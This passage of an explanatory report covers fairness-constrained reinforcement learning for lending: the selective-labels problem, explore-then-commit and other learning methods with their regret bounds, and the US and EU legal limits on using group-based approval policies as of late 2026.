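The match holds only within that range. If the profit floor is 0.03, a lender can reach a gap of zero by approving 50%, 80% or 100% of both groups, with profits of 0.070, 0.067 and 0.035. All three are equally good by the reversed standard, though one makes twice as many loans as another. A lender with a low floor would need a second goal to choose among them, such as making as many loans as possible. Any tolerance above 0.3 has no effect, because the most profitable policy already meets it.

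The two approaches also respond differently when loans become less profitable. Suppose the low-risk applicants become a little riskier, so that each loan to them earns 0.12 instead of 0.14. A lender with a tolerance of 0.1 keeps the gap at 0.1, and its profit falls from 0.077 to 0.066. A lender with a profit floor of 0.077 has to let the gap grow to about 0.28, so the downturn affects applicants instead of the lender.

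## Learning a fair policy while lending

The linear program and the cross-entropy search both start from a complete model of borrowers, which no real lender has. A lender doesn't know the transition probabilities, such as how much a refusal this year lowers an applicant's chance of repaying next year. It also never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The lender's data have *selective labels*, because its decisions determine which outcomes ("labels") it sees.

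The missing outcomes matter most for groups that have received few loans. Wen and colleagues point out that a lender with little data on minority borrowers may train a policy that wrongly treats them as high-risk and denies them loans.

### How refusals preserve a mistake

Suppose everyone in two groups repays with probability 0.90. At the interest rate in Wen and colleagues' simulation, each loan then earns 0.056 on average. The lender has made thousands of loans to group A, so it knows that group's repayment probability. It has made only 20 loans to group B, and by bad luck only 16 borrowers repaid, so it estimates the group's repayment probability at 0.80. This is below the break-even cutoff of 0.852, so the lender refuses everyone in group B and gets no new data that could correct its estimate.

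A lender that overestimates a group's repayment probability would correct the mistake, because it makes loans, sees the defaults and lowers its estimate. Underestimates persist, and they are more common when data are scarce. If the true probability is 0.90, the estimate falls below the cutoff about 32% of the time after 20 loans, but only about 2% of the time after 200.

Suppose the lender now faces an access constraint with a tolerance of 0.1, and that 800 people apply from group A each year and 200 from group B. If the lender keeps approving everyone in group A, it must approve at least 180 people in group B. It expects to lose about 11 on them (in units of one loan's principal), but approving no one in group B would mean refusing nine in ten applicants from group A, which would cost about 40. So it makes the 180 loans, and 162 of the borrowers repay. Group B has now repaid 178 of 200 loans,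 so the lender estimates its repayment rate at 0.89. From then on it approves the whole group because lending to it is profitable.

The constraint would not have this effect if the groups were the same size. The lender would then expect to lose less by refusing 90% of group A than by approving 90% of group B, so it would refuse the group A applicants and learn nothing about group B. Setting a minimum approval rate for each group would prevent this.

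A patient lender might not need a constraint. A hundred test loans to group B would lose about 6 if the estimated repayment rate of 0.80 were right. If the true rate were 0.90, they would gain about 6 and open up a profitable market. Experimenting is more valuable here than in the loan model, where a loan provides information about only one borrower.

### Who pays for the information

If group B's true repayment rate is only 80%, 36 of the 180 borrowers default. The lender loses 11 that year and in every later year that the constraint requires these loans.

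The loans also hurt the borrowers who default. With the score changes used earlier (75 points up for repayment, 150 down for default), a loan to someone with a repayment probability of 0.80 raises their score by 30 points on average, but the 36 borrowers who default lose 150 points each. At 0.90, 18 borrowers still default. The better estimate benefits the lender and later applicants from the group, but not the people whose defaults helped to produce it.

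The harm also depends on which applicants the lender approves in order to learn. Loans to applicants just below the cutoff cost the lender little and still help borrowers on average. A loan to someone with a 10% chance of repaying costs the lender 0.88 on average and lowers the borrower's score by an average of about 128 points. A lender that approves simulated applicants at random will make many such loans.

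### Approving at random, then committing

Random approval is nevertheless where Wen and colleagues start when the transitions are unknown. Their method is called *explore-then-commit*. Each applicant comes back for *T* decisions, there are *N* applicants in total, and the lender proceeds as follows:

1. For the first *N*₀ applicants, it tosses a fair coin at every decision.
2. It estimates each transition probability by counting. If 300 of 400 approvals in some state led to a certain next state, the estimate is 0.75.
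3. It works out the most profitable fair policy as if these estimates were exact, and uses that policy for everyone else.

A fixed approval probability leaves no access gap, so the coin flip keeps the lender fair even before it has learned anything. In the third step, the lender aims for a gap of ε/2 instead of ε to leave room for errors in the estimates.

*Regret* is the total reward that the lender loses because it has to learn. Wen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy is within the tolerance and the regret is at most of the order of

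(*N*^(2/3) + 1/ε²) × log(1/δ).

The average regret per applicant therefore shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−1/3), so it falls to a tenth when the number of applicants grows a thousandfold. The bound makes the lender look a little better than it should, because it compares the lender with the best policy whose gap is at most ε/4. With ε = 0.1, the lender is allowed a gap of 0.1 but is compared with a policy limited to 0.025.

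The guarantee requires an exploration phase of

*N*₀ = 128 *T*⁴ |*S*|² *R*²ₘₐₓ log(2|*S*|²|*A*|/δ) / (λ₀² ε̃²)

applicants. Here |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions, and *R*ₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward. The number λ₀ (unrelated to the risk penalty λ) is the share of time that the coin-tossing lender spends in the pair of state and action it visits least. For now, ε̃ can be the tolerance.

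Take a small problem with 100 states, two actions, ten decisions per applicant, a largest reward of 1, λ₀ = 0.001, a tolerance of 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The logarithm is about 13.6, so

*N*₀ ≈ 128 × 10⁴ × 10⁴ × 13.6 / (10⁻⁶ × 10⁻²) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁹.

That is about two billion times the world's population. The value of λ₀ is also generous, since only one applicant in 512 would be refused nine times in a row if a coin flip decided each application.

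Even this figure is a minimum, because the proof sets ε̃ to the smaller of ε and *N*^(−1/3), so the exploration phase grows with the total number of applicants. With the same values, exploration would end before the applicants ran out only if there were more than about 5 × 10⁵¹ applicants.

The number is so large because the proof allows for errors in every state adding up over all ten decisions. It requires each transition probability to be accurate to about one part in a million. The number is also inflated by a step that replaces λ₀ with λ₀² to simplify the formula. Without that step, about 9 × 10¹⁵ applicants would be enough, which is still a million times the world's population. The method may work with far less data than its guarantee requires.

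In Wen and colleagues' own test, the lender used only 100 of the 1,000 applicants for exploration. Regret rose quickly during those 100 and was almost flat afterwards, and the lender met the fairness constraint throughout all five runs. But this lender had to estimate only α and β, not the transition probabilities, because it already knew how each decision changes an applicant's record. A real lender would have to learn, for example, whether a refusal really harms the record a tenth as much as a default does.

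Exploration was also expensive. The average loan in this model loses about 0.20, so a lender that approves loans by coin toss loses about 0.10 per decision, or about 500 over 50 decisions for each of 100 applicants. Even a lender that knew everyone's repayment probability and had no fairness constraint could earn only about 3,060 from the other 900 applicants.

### Fairness at every step

*Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* changes both the learning method and the constraint, which requires equal approval rates at every decision instead of on average over time. The earlier two-year example, with equal-sized groups and high-risk borrowers who become low-risk when they repay, shows the difference:

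| Constraint | Majority approved, years 1 and 2 | Minority approved, years 1 and 2 | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80%, 80% | 50%, 50% | 0% |
| Equal averages over time | 80%, 80% | 85%, 74% | 7% |
| Equal rates every year | 80%, 71% | 80%, 71% | 10% |

When the lender has to be fair every year, first-year defaults again leave only 71% of the minority group low-risk in the second year. The cheapest way to restore parity is then to refuse loans to some low-risk majority customers. Both groups get fewer loans than under the averaged constraint, and the lender earns less.

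In return, the stepwise constraint rules out policies that deny loans to a group for years and make up for it later. A regulator could also check compliance every year, without waiting to see whether the lender makes up for earlier refusals.

To learn such a policy, the lender updates its decisions as data come in instead of exploring first. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward of decisions it has rarely tried. It also approves every applicant with at least a minimum probability, which falls from 10% after 1,000 episodes to 1% after a million. It tolerates a larger gap at first because its early estimates are too poor to enforce exact parity, so it may be unfair while it learns, unlike the lender that tosses a coin. Both the average lost reward and the unfairness shrink roughly in proportion to *k*^(−1/3), where *k* is the number of episodes.

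The assumptions behind these guarantees don't fit the loan model. Every state must be reachable from every other in a single step, but a borrower with three repayments on record can't go back to having none. The best fair policy must approve and refuse with positive probability at every record, but a single lottery should be enough in the loan model. The training data must also show whether each person was qualified, including those the lender refused.

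The accompanying experiment used credit-score data on Black and white borrowers, with five score levels, eight decisions per episode and up to about 262,000 episodes. The researchers deliberately biased the lender's payoffs so that, for the same score, a repaid loan earned nine times as much in one group as in the other, and a default cost a ninth as much. At the same level of reward, the constrained lender was fairer than one penalized for unfairness. This suggests the method can work on a small problem, but the researchers invented the rules for how scores change.

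### Steering a whole population

*Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023) treats the whole population as the state. Each action is a complete decision rule, such as a pair of cutoffs, and the population's mix of features and qualifications changes in response. The learner tries to minimise its total losses while keeping total unfairness below a limit. Because the state includes how many people in each group are qualified, the learner can aim to equalise qualifications instead of approvals.

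Their main algorithm, L-UCBFair, predicts each rule's long-run reward and long-run fairness from numerical features. It adds a bonus where its predictions are uncertain and adjusts a penalty on unfairness as it learns, much like the Lagrangian method. Over *K* episodes, total regret and total excess unfairness both grow in proportion to √*K*. After a million episodes, their averages per episode have shrunk by a factor of 1,000, compared with 100 for explore-then-commit.

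Yin and colleagues criticise Wen and colleagues' work as limited to explore-then-commit with a finite list of states and actions. This is true of the learning method, but Wen and colleagues' cross-entropy search can handle continuous records if the lender has a simulator.

The method is still impractical for a bank despite its better rate. The bound also contains the factor *H*²√(*d*³), where *H* is the number of periods in an episode and *d* the number of features. With ten periods and 20 features, and ignoring the other constants, it takes about 80 million episodes to bring average excess unfairness down to 0.1 per period. Explore-then-commit can follow many applicants at once, but here each episode takes the entire population through ten rounds of decisions and then starts again. A bank cannot repeat episodes this way because it has only one population and cannot reset it.

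Extra fairness in some episodes can also offset unfairness in others, because the algorithm's guarantee covers only the total across episodes. The algorithm requires data on the population's full mix of features and qualifications, including how many refused applicants would have repaid.

The guarantee also assumes that transitions and rewards are linear in the features, which Yin and colleagues say is often untrue. In their experiments, a neural network learned suitable features beforehand. They also tested R-TD3, a deep learning method that has no guarantee. They report that learners can give up some immediate reward to make the population fairer later. In their simulations, this avoided policies that equalise decisions now but widen the differences between groups and so require ever stronger intervention.

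### Measuring fairness when outcomes are missing

Whether a lender can measure its own fairness depends on the definition of fairness. It can check demographic parity by comparing approval rates across groups, even when repayment outcomes are missing. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* leaves that definition out for this reason and studies measures that depend on repayment, such as equal opportunity. The lender still needs repayment data to find a profitable policy under demographic parity.

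Looking only at approved applicants can completely hide a gap in equal opportunity. Among them, the approval rate for those who repaid is 100% in both groups, however many good applicants the lender refused. The measured gap is always zero, so an algorithm that tries to reduce it does nothing.

To correct for this, a lender can predict whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, but the more pessimistic its predictions are, the fairer it can seem. Suppose a lender approves 50 of 100 applicants in a group and 45 of them repay. Of the 50 it refuses, 30 would have repaid, so its true positive rate is 45/75, or 60%. If it predicts that only five of those 50 would have repaid, it calculates a rate of 45/50, or 90%.

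The SELLF algorithm is designed to keep these prediction errors small. It trains a predictor on approved borrowers but gives more weight to those who resemble refused applicants. If the lender approved 10% of people with a low score and 90% of people with a high one, SELLF gives a low-score borrower 81 times the weight of a high-score borrower when it estimates its error on refused applicants. This weighting fails if the lender approved no one with a low score. SELLF therefore also penalises policies that separate approvals from refusals too sharply, which leads it to approve some doubtful applicants. To keep the true gap within the tolerance, SELLF is designed to keep the measured gap to at most half the tolerance and allow the other half for prediction error. For equal opportunity, both limits are slightly stricter.

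In the lending test, credit scores run from 1 to 10 and move by one point after each loan, as in the shared environment. The lender gains 0.2 from a repaid loan and loses 0.8 on a default, so it breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.80. This is much closer to Wen and colleagues' 0.852 than the 0.50 in many earlier simulations. Each method trained on 500,000 decisions and then made 10,000 more, with a tolerance of 0.05:

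| Lender | Gap in true positive rates | Reward as reported | Reward less 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, profit only | 0.38 | 1,625 | 625 |
| Advantage penalty | 0.37 | 1,627 | 627 |
| ELBERT | 0.30 | 1,630 | 630 |
| FOCOPS | 0.41 | 1,627 | 627 |
| Advantage penalty, sees all outcomes | 0.05 | 1,157 | 157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 | 246 |
| SELLF, refuses unlikely approvals | 0.05 | 1,326 | 326 |

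The two advantage-penalty rows are the clearest evidence that missing outcomes matter. The method lends like a policy that maximizes profit alone when it has outcomes only for approved borrowers, but its gap falls to 0.05 when it has outcomes for all applicants. SELLF achieves a similar gap without that information.

The last column subtracts the 1,000 that each lender starts with, because the reported rewards appear to include it. In a bail simulation with the same starting amount, FOCOPS scored exactly 1,000 in every run, as it would if it never granted bail. SELLF earned 61% less than PPO after this subtraction, compared with 23% less before it. The section on deep reinforcement learning is therefore wrong to say that SELLF earned more than PPO. SELLF earned more only than the advantage-penalty lender that saw all outcomes, so these results are not evidence that PPO missed a more profitable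 policy.

The version of SELLF in the last row refuses anyone whose approval probability would be below 25% and randomises only for the rest. It earned more than standard SELLF and stayed within the tolerance, even though refusing people outright breaks the assumption that everyone the lender might refuse previously had some chance of approval. A real lender would find this version easier to accept than a policy that occasionally approves someone with hardly any chance of repaying.

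Pushing the lender too hard to collect data can also make it less fair. In a separate test, SELLF had to equalise *accuracy*, the share of applicants who are approved and would repay or refused and would default. Of five weights for the penalty on sharp lines, 0.1 produced the smallest true gap in accuracy and 0.2 the largest, because at 0.2 the lender approved too many people. If the lender approves everyone, its accuracy in each group equals the group's repayment rate, so groups that repay at different rates have different accuracy. Under demographic parity or equal opportunity, the same mistake would only reduce profit.

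### Learning from old loan records

All these methods learn by making decisions about real people. The 2024 survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* calls reinforcement learning data-intensive and often unsuitable for real-world use. Banks already have years of loan records, so learning from those alone would be attractive. Wen and colleagues called this an important open problem in 2021. In May 2026, *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* still listed it as future work, noting that letting a policy learn through live decisions might be infeasible when the stakes are high.

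Old records contain little information about the loans that a fairness constraint would add. If the bank used a strict cutoff, it has no repayment data on anyone below it. Suppose instead that loan officers made exceptions for 200 of 10,000 applicants just below the cutoff, and 160 of them repaid. The estimated repayment probability is 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.745 to 0.855. This interval includes the break-even cutoff of 0.852, so the bank can't be sure that lending to the other 9,800 would lose money.

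The estimate could also be too high. Officers may have made exceptions for applicants they knew to be reliable from information that isn't in the file. SELLF assumes this didn't happen, since it requires that the decision provide no information about repayment beyond the recorded features and group. A bank can guarantee this for new decisions by randomising approvals, but not for past ones.

Long-run effects are even harder to estimate. A borrower's history shows the results of a new policy only until the old and new policies would have made different decisions. If they agree 90% of the time, about 35% of histories match after ten decisions and only 0.5% after 50. The bank can use more of its data by estimating each transition separately and combining the estimates in an MDP, but then the MDP's state must include everything about a borrower's past that affects what happens next. The bank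 also has to estimate the harm from refusals, and it has no records of what happened to refused applicants who never came back. Credit bureau data could show how some of them handled loans from other lenders.

A common precaution when learning from fixed data is to avoid decisions that the data hardly cover. In lending, these are mostly loans to people the bank used to refuse. A cautious policy would keep refusing them. If the old refusals fell mainly on one group, the policy would either preserve the access gap or close it by refusing more people in the other group.

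## Whether a real lender could use such a policy

In the one-year example with equal-sized groups, the most profitable way for the lender to reach exact parity is to approve every low-risk minority applicant and refuse three in eight low-risk majority applicants at random. Two people who are equally likely to repay can therefore get different decisions because of their group. US law forbids this much more firmly than it forbids the access gap that the policy removes.

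### Same record, different decision

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination against applicants for any kind of credit on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. The Fair Housing Act gives similar protection to mortgage applicants. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of such a characteristic. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral rule that disadvantages one group more than others without a good enough business reason. Both Acts prohibit disparate treatment of any applicant, whether from a majority or a minority group.

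The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules under ECOA, known as Regulation B. The latest version, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), allows a statistical scoring system to use age, within limits, but no other protected characteristic.

The policy from the linear program breaks this rule because the applicant's group is part of the state. Using separate cutoffs for each group to achieve equal opportunity breaks it too. Even the race-blind policy in Wen and colleagues' simulation may break it, because the lender's initial estimate of each applicant includes a group average. To comply, a lender would have to give applicants with the same record the same initial estimate.

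Lotteries create another difficulty because Regulation B entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons for the decision. For a low-risk majority applicant in the example, the true reasons would be their group and the lottery result.

ECOA does have an exception for *special purpose credit programs*, which serve people who would otherwise go without credit. Until 2026, a for-profit lender with a suitable written plan could limit such a program to a racial group or to women. The CFPB has barred for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. It has also withdrawn its guidance on setting up these programs, as Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports.

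A lender can still do part of what the fair policy does without using race. One of the CFPB's examples of a special purpose program is a product for people who miss the usual standards because they are new to credit. Minority applicants in the loan model have shorter records, and a patient lender can profit from testing people with short records. Such a lender could offer small first loans to everyone with a short record.

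### Whether an unequal effect is still unlawful

For decades, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", under which a neutral lending rule could violate ECOA because of its results. In April 2025, an executive order by President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB then removed the effects test, effective 21 July 2026.

The legal dispute is over the wording of ECOA's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race and the other characteristics. The CFPB reads "on the basis of" as a reference to the lender's reasons, and points out that ECOA has no phrase about consequences, such as "otherwise make unavailable" in the Fair Housing Act. Opponents answer that a Senate committee wrote in 1976 that courts were free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices. They also cite the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court that has held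 that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims.

Their best argument comes from the Fair Housing Act. Its section on businesses that deal in real-estate transactions, including mortgage lenders, also has no phrase about consequences, yet the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB replies that the Court barely explained this step and relied on an older case in which neighbouring words did refer to effects. That is a fair criticism of the Court's reasoning, but the CFPB must still argue that two similarly worded bans on lending discrimination have different meanings.

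The Supreme Court has never decided the question for ECOA. Two lawsuits may bring it there:

- The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington in May 2026. Two of the plaintiffs are private companies, one selling statistical analysis to clients such as banks and the other developing software, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and the written arguments run until 12 January 2027. In its later report on the case, Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects appeals whoever wins, and thinks the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB.
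- The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, gives the plaintiffs' side, including their objection to the new limits on special purpose programs.

Mortgage lenders are in a different position because *Inclusive Communities* still binds the courts. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development, or HUD (2026), proposed deleting its disparate-impact rules and leaving the subject to judges. In August, HUD (2026) still described the deletion as a proposal. Even if HUD deletes the rules, it can't overrule the Supreme Court's reading of the Act, so people can still bring disparate-impact claims.

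States have their own laws. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 that civil rights protections in lending and other fields remain enforceable (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards decisions based on race, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). No judge had ruled on the complaint when Romero wrote, a day after the filing.

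In early December 2026, the position is roughly this:

| Law | Credit it covers | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA | All credit | Prohibited | Not recognised by the CFPB since July 2026; under challenge in two lawsuits |
| Fair Housing Act | Mortgages and other housing credit | Prohibited | Prohibited, under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision |
| New Jersey's rule | Home lending, among other fields | (Not the rule's subject) | Prohibited; under challenge |

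Even the strictest of these laws does not require equal approval rates. A lender can defend an access gap by showing that its rule serves a legitimate business need and that no less discriminatory rule would meet that need as well. A lender that accurately estimated everyone's repayment probability and used one break-even cutoff would have a strong defence, even for a gap of about 33 percentage points, which is what its rule would produce in Wen and colleagues' simulated population.

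Some opponents of the CFPB's change argued that disparate-impact law disadvantages no one, because credit applicants do not compete for a limited number of places. A parity constraint makes the groups compete even without such a limit, because it can reward the lender for rejecting good customers in the majority. A law that only requires lenders to choose the least discriminatory of equally useful rules does not create that incentive.

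### Using the group label only in training

A lender might try to avoid disparate treatment by using applicants' demographic groups to train the policy but not to make lending decisions. The trained policy would then make the same decision for any two applicants with the same file. This restriction can make parity far more expensive for the lender.

In the one-year example with equal-sized groups, a lender that sees only an applicant's risk has to give all applicants with the same risk the same approval probability. The access gap is then 0.30 times the difference between the low-risk and high-risk approval probabilities. Exact parity requires these probabilities to be equal, so the lender has to ignore risk, and its best option is to approve everyone.

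Now suppose it also sees which side of town an applicant lives on. In this town, 80% of the minority and 20% of the majority live in the east, and within each group the two sides are equally creditworthy. The address adds nothing to the lender's knowledge of repayment once it knows the applicant's risk. Under a parity constraint, the algorithm uses it all the same:

| What the lender can use when it decides | Majority approved | Minority approved | Profit lost |
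|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, with no fairness constraint | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| Risk and group | 50% | 50% | 23% |
| Risk only | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| Risk and side of town | 44% | 44% | 32% |

In the last row, the lender approves every low-risk applicant in the east and refuses 56% of those in the west. It refuses minority applicants in the west along with their neighbours, so the minority gets fewer loans than it would with no fairness constraint. The lender could have approved 83% of both groups for almost exactly the same profit by lending to most of the high-risk applicants in the east.

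The side of town is a *proxy*, a neutral-looking variable that stands in for group membership. The CFPB dropped the effects test but kept a ban on proxies that a lender designs or applies with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people because of a protected characteristic. Suppose a lender trains its policy to equalise approval rates by race, and the resulting rule favours one side of town for reasons unrelated to repayment. The lender would find it hard to deny that intention, even though nobody chose the variable by hand.

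Regulation B also restricts the training data. Lenders may collect some protected information only to test their own compliance, and may not consider it when they evaluate creditworthiness. It is not obvious from the rule whether training a scoring model on this information counts as considering it.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Many scoring models can predict repayment about equally well and still approve different people. A lender can train many models that don't use race or sex and compare their access gaps. If one has a smaller gap than the current model and is about as profitable, it is a *less discriminatory alternative*.

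Suppose a lender's current model approves 60% of majority applicants and 30% of minority applicants. An alternative model that uses rent payments instead of length of employment approves 58% and 38%, which cuts the gap from 30 points to 20, but profit is 0.5% lower. A lender willing to give up 1% of its profit would switch, and would stop there if no other model met that limit. A lender with a parity constraint and a tolerance of 0.1 would have to reduce the gap to 10 points, however much profit it lost.

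The search therefore aims for fairness while requiring a minimum profit, as Alamdari and colleagues did with their simulated bank. The lender uses the group label only to compare finished models and includes only variables that predict repayment. This puts the lender in a better legal position than a parity constraint does, although a critic could still object that the lender chose the model partly for its racial effect.

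Such a search can achieve more when there are more good models to choose from. In the one-year example, where the lender sees only risk, giving up 1% of profit would narrow the gap by half a percentage point. Richer credit files would allow the lender to narrow it further. On the seven data sets that Kozodoi and colleagues studied, lenders could cheaply remove some, but not all, of the unfairness.

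The burden of proof also matters. According to the mortgage bankers' complaint, as Romero reports it, federal law requires the person challenging the lender to prove that a less discriminatory alternative was available, while New Jersey requires the lender to prove that none was. A lender can't test every possible model, so it couldn't meet the New Jersey standard if a court applied it literally. If the court instead required a reasonable search, lenders could comply without using race in any decision.

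Removing the effects test from ECOA took away the main federal reason to run these searches for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. The removal may not change practice much at large banks. Several industry commenters told the CFPB that the Fair Housing Act and state law would still require them to monitor the effects of their policies.

### The European Union

EU law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination, and its directives on race and sex cover both in access to services. The AI Act of 2024 classes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when its purpose is to detect fraud. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their training data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. Neither the directives nor the Act requires equal approval rates.

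The AI Act is more permissive than Regulation B on the use of sensitive data. A provider of a high-risk system may process information such as ethnic origin, under strict safeguards, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Act's original text applied the high-risk duties to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so when they bind lenders depends on the outcome of that proposal.

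### Who knows an applicant's group

A US lender can't measure its access gap without knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Outside mortgage lending, it usually lacks this information because Regulation B generally prohibits lenders from asking applicants about their race or sex. The exceptions include self-testing and the monitoring of home loans.

Most mortgage lenders have to record applicants' race, ethnicity and sex and report them under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The data also include income, the size of the loan and whether the lender approved it. This is enough to calculate approval rates by group, but not to train the policies in the earlier sections. The records don't show whether borrowers repaid. They also don't link one person's applications over time, so nobody could use them to estimate how much a refusal harms an applicant's later chances.

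In May 2026, the CFPB narrowed a separate reporting rule for small-business lenders. According to the agency's summary, *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders no longer have to report prices or reasons for refusal, and they record race and ethnicity only in broad categories. The rule also no longer covers agricultural loans, small-dollar transactions or merchant cash advances. A regulator could still compare approval rates between broad groups, but would find it harder to tell why they differ.

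For other kinds of credit, lenders and regulators often infer race from surnames, addresses and census data. Mistakes in these labels distort the measured gap in approval rates. Suppose a lender approves 60% of the majority and 40% of the minority, the groups are the same size, and 80% of the inferred labels in each group are correct. If the mistakes are unrelated to creditworthiness, the approval rate is 56% for people labelled "majority" and 44% for those labelled "minority", so the measured gap is 12 points instead of 20. A lender that trained its policy to a measured gap of 10 points would have a true gap of about 17 points. With the same error rate and a minority share of 29%, as in Wen and colleagues' simulation, the true gap would be about 19 points.

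Mistakes in labeling applicants by group can also make the approval gap look too large. Suppose half of the minority applicants live in a mostly minority district, where the lender approves 30% of them, and half live elsewhere, where it approves 50%. All the majority applicants live elsewhere. If the lender infers group from address alone, it labels only the applicants from the district as minority. It then measures approval rates of 57% for the applicants it labels majority and 30% for those it labels minority, a gap of 27 points. The true rates are 60% and 40%, a gap of 20 points.

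A lender therefore can't correct its measurements with one standard adjustment. It would need to check the inferred labels against a sample of applicants who have reported their own race. Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep using inferred labels to check their compliance. Using them to decide applications would raise a separate concern, because an inferred race is a proxy for race.

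### From design to deployment

The studies in the earlier sections trained or tested lending policies on simulated applicants or past credit data. None documents a lender using reinforcement learning for approvals, credit limits or prices, with or without an access constraint. Lenders may still use it privately, since they have little reason to publish their approval rules.

*A Learning and Control Perspective for Microfinance* (Kurniawan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) proposes an approval policy for institutions that make small loans to poor people, often in places with no credit scores. The policy adjusts its approval probabilities after each round of loans, without first estimating anyone's chance of default. It also allows for missing information and for group loans, in which all members are liable if one fails to pay.

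For each loan of 1, the lender's reward is *r* + *e* if the borrower repays and −1 + *e* if not, where *r* is the interest rate and *e* is a bonus for making the loan. The bonus lowers the break-even cutoff from 1/(1 + *r*) to (1 − *e*)/(1 + *r*). At the interest rate in Wen and colleagues' simulation, a bonus of 0.1 would lower it from 0.852 to 0.767. Kurniawan and colleagues note that microfinance institutions often receive subsidies, which could pay for the bonus. But they cite a World Bank suggestion that no more than 5% of loans should be overdue. A borrower at the lower cutoff defaults 23% of the time, so to stay within that limit the institution could make only a few such loans among many safer ones.

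The design offers two ways to add fairness to the reward. One subtracts a penalty whenever a group's approval rate falls below a target, such as a minimum rate for women. This works like the minimum rate that Mittelstadt and colleagues propose. The other subtracts a penalty in proportion to the gap between two groups. The policy can shrink this gap by making the better-off group worse off (levelling down), and the method is as sensitive to the penalty's weight as the Lagrangian method is.

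Applicants' characteristics in this model come from the same distribution in every round, so neither a loan nor a refusal affects anyone's later ability to repay. The policy learns over time, but it does not plan for the long-run effects on borrowers that Wen and colleagues set out to study. Kurniawan and colleagues tested the policy on real and synthetic datasets, but it is still a design and does not describe how any institution lends.
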